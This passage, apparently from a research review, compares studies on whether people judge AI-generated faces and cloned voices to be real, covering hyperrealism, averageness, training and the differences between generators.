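When both faces were of the same kind, people did worse with AI faces, as face-space theory predicts. The overall advantage for AI faces came entirely from the mixed pairs, which had one AI face and one real face. In those pairs, people chose the AI face 79.8% of the time when they had seen it before and 41.8% of the time when they had not, or about 61% on average. They seem to have leaned toward the AI face whether or not it was the right answer. This would happen if average-looking faces felt familiar even when they were new. Sulimani and colleagues similarly suggest that AI faces resemble one another, so people easily mistake a new one for one they saw earlier.

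The evidence is limited because each person saw only eight pairs of each kind. The AI faces and photographs also came from different sources, so the AI faces might have been easy to confuse because of how the website renders them rather than because they are close to an average face.

Finally, participants judged whether each face they had studied was AI or human. They were right about 65% of the time for both AI and human faces, so there was no AI hyperrealism. Having already seen the faces twice may have helped them. Two thirds of participants mentioned skin texture or other surface cues. AI faces can apparently be similar enough to confuse people's memory without being mistaken for human.

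### Different kinds of averageness

One defense of the face-space explanation is that these studies measured different things. Landmarks capture the shape of the face but leave out skin, color and hair. Recognition networks respond to whatever helps them tell people apart, which may include all of these. Ratings depend on what people notice. Ivory and Nightingale suggest that statistical and perceived averageness may not match closely, or that super-recognizers rely on some other cue that they mistake for averageness.

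Firefly's faces give some reason to think so. Their landmarks are more average than those of photographed faces, but when Ivory and colleagues asked viewers how much 20 of the Firefly faces would stand out in a crowd, the viewers rated them slightly more distinctive than photographs (3.18 against 3.05 on a five-point scale). The landmark results count for less if perceived averageness matters most, but Miller and colleagues' figure of .01 comes from a measure of perceived averageness.

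Even if every measure showed that AI faces are more average, this would not establish that averageness makes them look human, because StyleGAN2 faces differ from photographs in many other ways, any of which could be responsible. Researchers could test this more directly by varying the generator's truncation setting, ψ, to make more and less average versions of the same white face. They could then see whether viewers judge the more average versions human more often. They would also need to check image quality, because ψ changes it too.

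## Repeating the test with other viewers and newer image generators

Most of the results so far come from one set of faces that Nightingale and Farid selected for their 2022 study. Other teams have made their own AI faces and tested other viewers. Some found AI hyperrealism as strong as in Experiment 1, while others found that people could tell AI faces from real ones.

### New faces from generative adversarial networks

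Gray and colleagues came closest to repeating Experiment 1 with new images. They showed viewers 80 StyleGAN3 faces and 80 photographs from FFHQ, one at a time, for up to ten seconds each. Three quarters of the faces were white. The ordinary viewers, also mostly white, were 61 people from Prolific and 62 volunteers with average scores on face-recognition tests. Without training, these two groups judged 69% and 70% of the AI faces to be human. Their average d′ and response bias imply that they judged about 55% of the photographs to be human.

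Hyperrealism also appeared with the new faces. The mean d′ was −0.49 in one group and −0.47 in the other, almost the same as in Experiment 1. Dunn and colleagues had found a weaker effect with StyleGAN2, so Gray and colleagues suggest that StyleGAN3's faces are more convincing. But Experiment 1 also used StyleGAN2 and found an effect just as large as StyleGAN3's. The non-white faces in the new set may have hidden a small improvement.

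In a second experiment, new viewers saw an AI face and a photograph side by side and had to pick the AI face. Ordinary viewers were right only 42% of the time. As with the pairs in Shen's study, a general habit of answering "human" can't explain this result. Super-recognizers did better but were still close to guessing, with 54% accuracy on pairs and a d′ of 0.02 on single faces.

The team also tested a five-minute training session that pointed out flaws in AI faces, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth, and then gave viewers practice with feedback. Trained viewers from Prolific caught 51% of the AI faces, compared with 31% for untrained viewers. The training apparently removed hyperrealism but left them performing at about chance, with a d′ of −0.07. Trained super-recognizers caught 64% and had a d′ of 0.74. However, the team recruited trained and untrained viewers separately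 instead of assigning people to groups at random. The trained Prolific viewers also spent nearly twice as long on each face, so the training may have worked partly by slowing them down.

Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2022), in *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces*, randomly assigned 280 viewers, mostly young Europeans, to groups. Each viewer judged 20 faces from a pool of 50 StyleGAN2 images and 50 FFHQ photographs. The 72 people in the control group, who received no help, judged 48.3% of the AI faces and 68.4% of the photographs human, which is the opposite of hyperrealism.

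Bray and colleagues used StyleGAN2's images without discarding the bad ones, and chose the photographs at random. Either decision could have made the task easier, and a much larger study helps to separate their effects. Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, also used randomly chosen FFHQ photographs, but removed StyleGAN2 images with visible flaws. Their 2,203 American students each rated 200 faces on a scale from fake to real. They placed 69% of the AI faces and 67% of the photographs on the "real" side.

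Viewers judged the photographs human almost equally often in the two studies, but they judged the screened AI faces human 21 percentage points more often than the unscreened ones. This suggests that screening has a large effect, although the studies also differed in other ways. For example, Bray and colleagues offered viewers a bonus for good performance and asked them to explain every answer, which may have made them look more carefully.

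Pehlivanoglu and colleagues describe their result as AI hyperrealism, but a two-point difference is very small. Another of their measures shows a slight difference in the opposite direction. The average viewer would rate a randomly chosen photograph higher than a randomly chosen AI face about 53% of the time.

The students and the viewers in Experiment 1 judged AI faces human about equally often (69% and 66%), but the students judged 67% of the photographs human and the earlier viewers only 51%. Nightingale and Farid had screened their photographs and matched them to AI faces, so ordinary portraits probably contain more evidence that they are real than theirs do. Part of the effect in Experiment 1 may therefore come from photographs that look less obviously real than most of FFHQ.

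A related study from the same university, *When fakes feel real* (Washburn, Lin and colleagues, 2026), fits this idea. It also compared screened StyleGAN2 faces with random FFHQ photographs, but replaced every background with plain gray. In a brain scanner, 61 younger and 86 older adults saw each face for six seconds and, during the last three, rated it from −5 (certainly fake) to 5 (certainly real). Hyperrealism appeared in both groups and was much stronger in the older one. Younger adults gave AI faces an average of 0.43 and photographs 0.18, while older adults gave AI faces 1.28 and photographs 0.17.

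Washburn and colleagues also turned off the truncation trick by setting ψ to 1, so the generator did not pull its faces toward the average. Hyperrealism evidently doesn't require the trick. This is only weak evidence against the face-space explanation, because they then chose the best-looking images by hand and may have favored average faces.

In the brain scans, the anterior insula, a region that responds to untrustworthy faces among other things, was less active for AI faces than for photographs. It was also less active when people rated a face as more real. But the team found no age difference in this response, so the response doesn't explain why older adults were fooled more.

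### Faces from diffusion models

McGuire, Bohacek and colleagues (2026) compared GAN faces, diffusion faces from Adobe Firefly, and photographs in *AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy*. According to Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers*, 169 people judged 96 faces of varied race, sex and age, and were right 58.4% of the time. The participants found the Firefly faces less realistic than the GAN faces. The university also reports that the newer technology fools people about a third of the time.

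A second group rated how trustworthy the faces looked, from 1 to 7. Photographs averaged 4.03, GAN faces 4.36 and Firefly faces 4.70. Firefly faces were trusted most but judged human less often than GAN faces, so people probably don't call a face human simply because it looks trustworthy. McGuire suggests that the two judgments involve different psychological mechanisms.

Ivory and colleagues used 20 of these Firefly faces and 20 of the 2022 photographs, with Black, East Asian, South Asian and white faces in both sets. Their 172 viewers were aged 18 to 30. Just over half were Black and about a third were white. Ivory and colleagues report that viewers judged 36.8% of photographs and 21.3% of AI faces to be real, but these figures appear to be shares of all the trials. Doubling them gives 73.6% of photographs and 42.7% of AI faces, which matches the reported accuracy of 65.5%. The mean d′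 was 0.85, and only 13% of viewers scored at or below chance, whereas about three quarters of viewers in Experiment 1 had a d′ below zero.

These viewers also had some insight into their performance. Their confidence averaged 3.83 on a five-point scale when they were right and 3.51 when they were wrong. People who said they relied more on skin smoothness were more accurate, whereas smoothness had been almost useless for spotting the StyleGAN2 faces in Experiment 1.

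Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, found nearly the reverse with faces made in ChatGPT. They took 96 of the 2022 photographs, divided equally among the same four racial groups. They uploaded each one to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and asked for a fictional person with a similar appearance, background and lighting. They report that DALL·E, a diffusion model, generated the images. They then adjusted the color, brightness, contrast and blur of each AI image by hand to match the original photograph.

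The 110 viewers, 76% of them white, had no time limit. Using a statistical model, Kramer and colleagues estimate that a typical viewer would judge a typical AI face real 80% of the time and a typical photograph real 62% of the time. The simple averages are lower and easier to compare with other studies. Viewers classified 58% of the photographs and 43% of all images correctly, so they must have judged about 72% of the AI faces real. The mean d′ was −0.50, almost the same as in Experiment 1, even though three quarters of the faces were non-white.

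The table compares these results with those of Sulimani and colleagues, who used only white faces. The Bray and Gray figures are for untrained viewers.

| Study | AI faces | Race of faces | Viewers | AI faces judged human | Photographs judged human | Hyperrealism? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bray and colleagues | StyleGAN2, unscreened | Mixed | 72, mostly European | 48% | 68% | No |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | StyleGAN2, screened | Mixed | 2,203 US students | 69% | 67% | Not clearly |
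| Gray and colleagues | StyleGAN3 | 75% white | 123, mostly white | 69–70% | About 55% | Yes |
| Sulimani and colleagues | Generated Photos website | White | 54 English speakers | 35% | 65% | No |
| Ivory and colleagues | Adobe Firefly | Four groups | 172, 53% Black | 43% | 74% | No |
| Kramer and colleagues | ChatGPT, adjusted by hand | Four groups | 110, 76% white | 72% | 58% | Yes |

### Why the results differ

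The type of generator cannot be the whole explanation, because Firefly and DALL·E are both diffusion models and the gap in d′ between the two studies is 1.35. Individual generators seem to matter. McGuire and colleagues made the most direct comparison available by showing the same people GAN and Firefly faces, but their study doesn't separate the effect of the generator from the effects of the prompts and the choice of images. Newer GANs have tended to produce more convincing faces. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which viewers spotted faces from older generators more easily than those from StyleGAN and StyleGAN2.

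Differences in prompting and editing could plausibly explain the gap between the Firefly and ChatGPT results. Kramer and colleagues gave ChatGPT a specific photograph to imitate, then matched the image quality by hand. Adding blur to an AI image could hide unnaturally smooth skin, the one cue linked to accuracy in the Firefly study. Researchers could test this by showing some viewers the original images and others the adjusted ones. Kramer and colleagues showed only the adjusted images.

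The racial mix of the faces is a less likely reason, since both studies used the same four groups, but their viewers differed. Ivory and colleagues suggest that hyperrealism may depend on whether AI faces resemble the faces a viewer knows best. That would fit the lower share of white viewers in their study, but they did not compare viewers of different races. Sulimani and colleagues didn't find hyperrealism, so white faces alone are not enough to produce it.

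Another difference is that Ivory and colleagues began by showing viewers four labeled AI faces and four labeled photographs, followed by three practice trials with feedback. Bray and colleagues had tested part of this help separately by having one randomly assigned group first study 20 labeled AI faces. That group then judged 38.0% of new AI faces human, about ten points fewer than the control group, but it also judged nine points fewer of the photographs human. The group rates give a d′ of 0.55, against 0.52 for the control group, so the examples made people more suspicious of both kinds of face without making them much better at telling them apart.

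Written advice about common flaws didn't significantly improve overall accuracy either. It was 64% in the two groups that received advice and 60% in the control group.

These results may underestimate how much labeled examples help people who show hyperrealism. Those people tend to mistake AI faces for real ones and real faces for AI, so seeing a few labeled faces of each kind might be enough to correct them. Bray's viewers already labeled most faces correctly. Gray's training, which included feedback, raised d′ by about 0.4 in ordinary viewers who started below zero. Even an improvement of that size would account for less than a third of the gap between the Firefly and ChatGPT studies.

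Viewing time probably doesn't explain the difference. Ivory's viewers saw each face for only 2.75 seconds but did much better than Kramer's, who had no time limit. Washburn and colleagues found hyperrealism when each face was shown for six seconds, and it also appeared in Experiment 1, where viewing time was unlimited. None of these studies varied viewing time while keeping everything else the same, so it might still have a smaller effect.

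Hyperrealism also seems to depend on which faces viewers compare. Gauthier (2026), in *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent*, tested this with faces made by ChatGPT and poor-quality webcam photographs of real people. In one study, 68 participants saw pairs of faces that differed in race and sex. In another, 101 participants saw the same faces in pairs matched for race and sex. Hyperrealism was strong in both studies but significantly stronger in the second. Matching the faces probably drew attention to the more polished look of the AI images, which most people took as a sign that they were real.

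The faces stayed the same, so the images alone can't explain the change, but the two groups of viewers may have differed. The effect also wasn't limited to white faces. Together with Kramer's result, this suggests that the racial asymmetry in the 2022 data may not apply to ChatGPT's faces. But polished AI images have an unusual advantage over bad webcam pictures, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary photographs.

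Most of Gauthier's viewers could tell there were two kinds of image, but they varied in whether they labeled them correctly. Viewers who were better at recognizing objects in general chose the correct labels more often. In the second study, these viewers also improved faster during the task, without any feedback.

Viewers' judgments of the 2022 photographs might also depend on which AI faces appear with them. The original viewers judged about half of the photographs human. Kramer's viewers judged 58% of the ones they saw human, up from 51% for the same 96 images in 2022, and Ivory's judged 74% of a smaller selection human. Perhaps a photograph looks more real beside a Firefly face than beside a ChatGPT one. Ivory's selection may also have contained easier photographs, and the labeled examples could have helped.

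These tests used older image generators. Washburn's study came out in October 2026 but used StyleGAN2, and Gauthier's faces came from GPT-4o. Their results may not hold for the generators people use now.

### Voice clones

Ivory and colleagues also tested their 172 participants on voices, using recordings from *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, a 2025 study by Lavan, Irvine and colleagues. Half were of real speakers reading a sentence, and half were clones of speakers' voices made with a tool from ElevenLabs. Participants could play each recording only once. After the same doubling as for the faces, they judged 56.5% of the real voices and 48.6% of the clones to be human. The mean d′ was 0.20, so they did slightly better than chance but much worse than with faces.

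People who were good at judging faces were hardly any better than others at judging voices. Performance on one task explained only about 2% of the variation in the other, and the relationship narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants' confidence was a poorer guide to their accuracy for voices than for faces. On a measure of insight where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they averaged 0.59 for faces and 0.48 for voices.

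Lavan and colleagues had likewise found that voice clones often passed for real voices but did not seem more human than real ones. Listeners more easily spotted generic text-to-speech voices, which don't imitate a particular person. Real voices sounded less real to people who heard them alongside good clones than to those who heard them alongside text-to-speech. Similarly, how real a photograph looks may depend on the other images shown with it.

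Ivory's participants rated real and cloned voices as almost equally distinctive, at 3.21 and 3.22 out of 5. The team suggests this may be why the clones weren't hyperrealistic. A clone copies one person's voice, including its quirks, so it may be less likely to sound unusually average.
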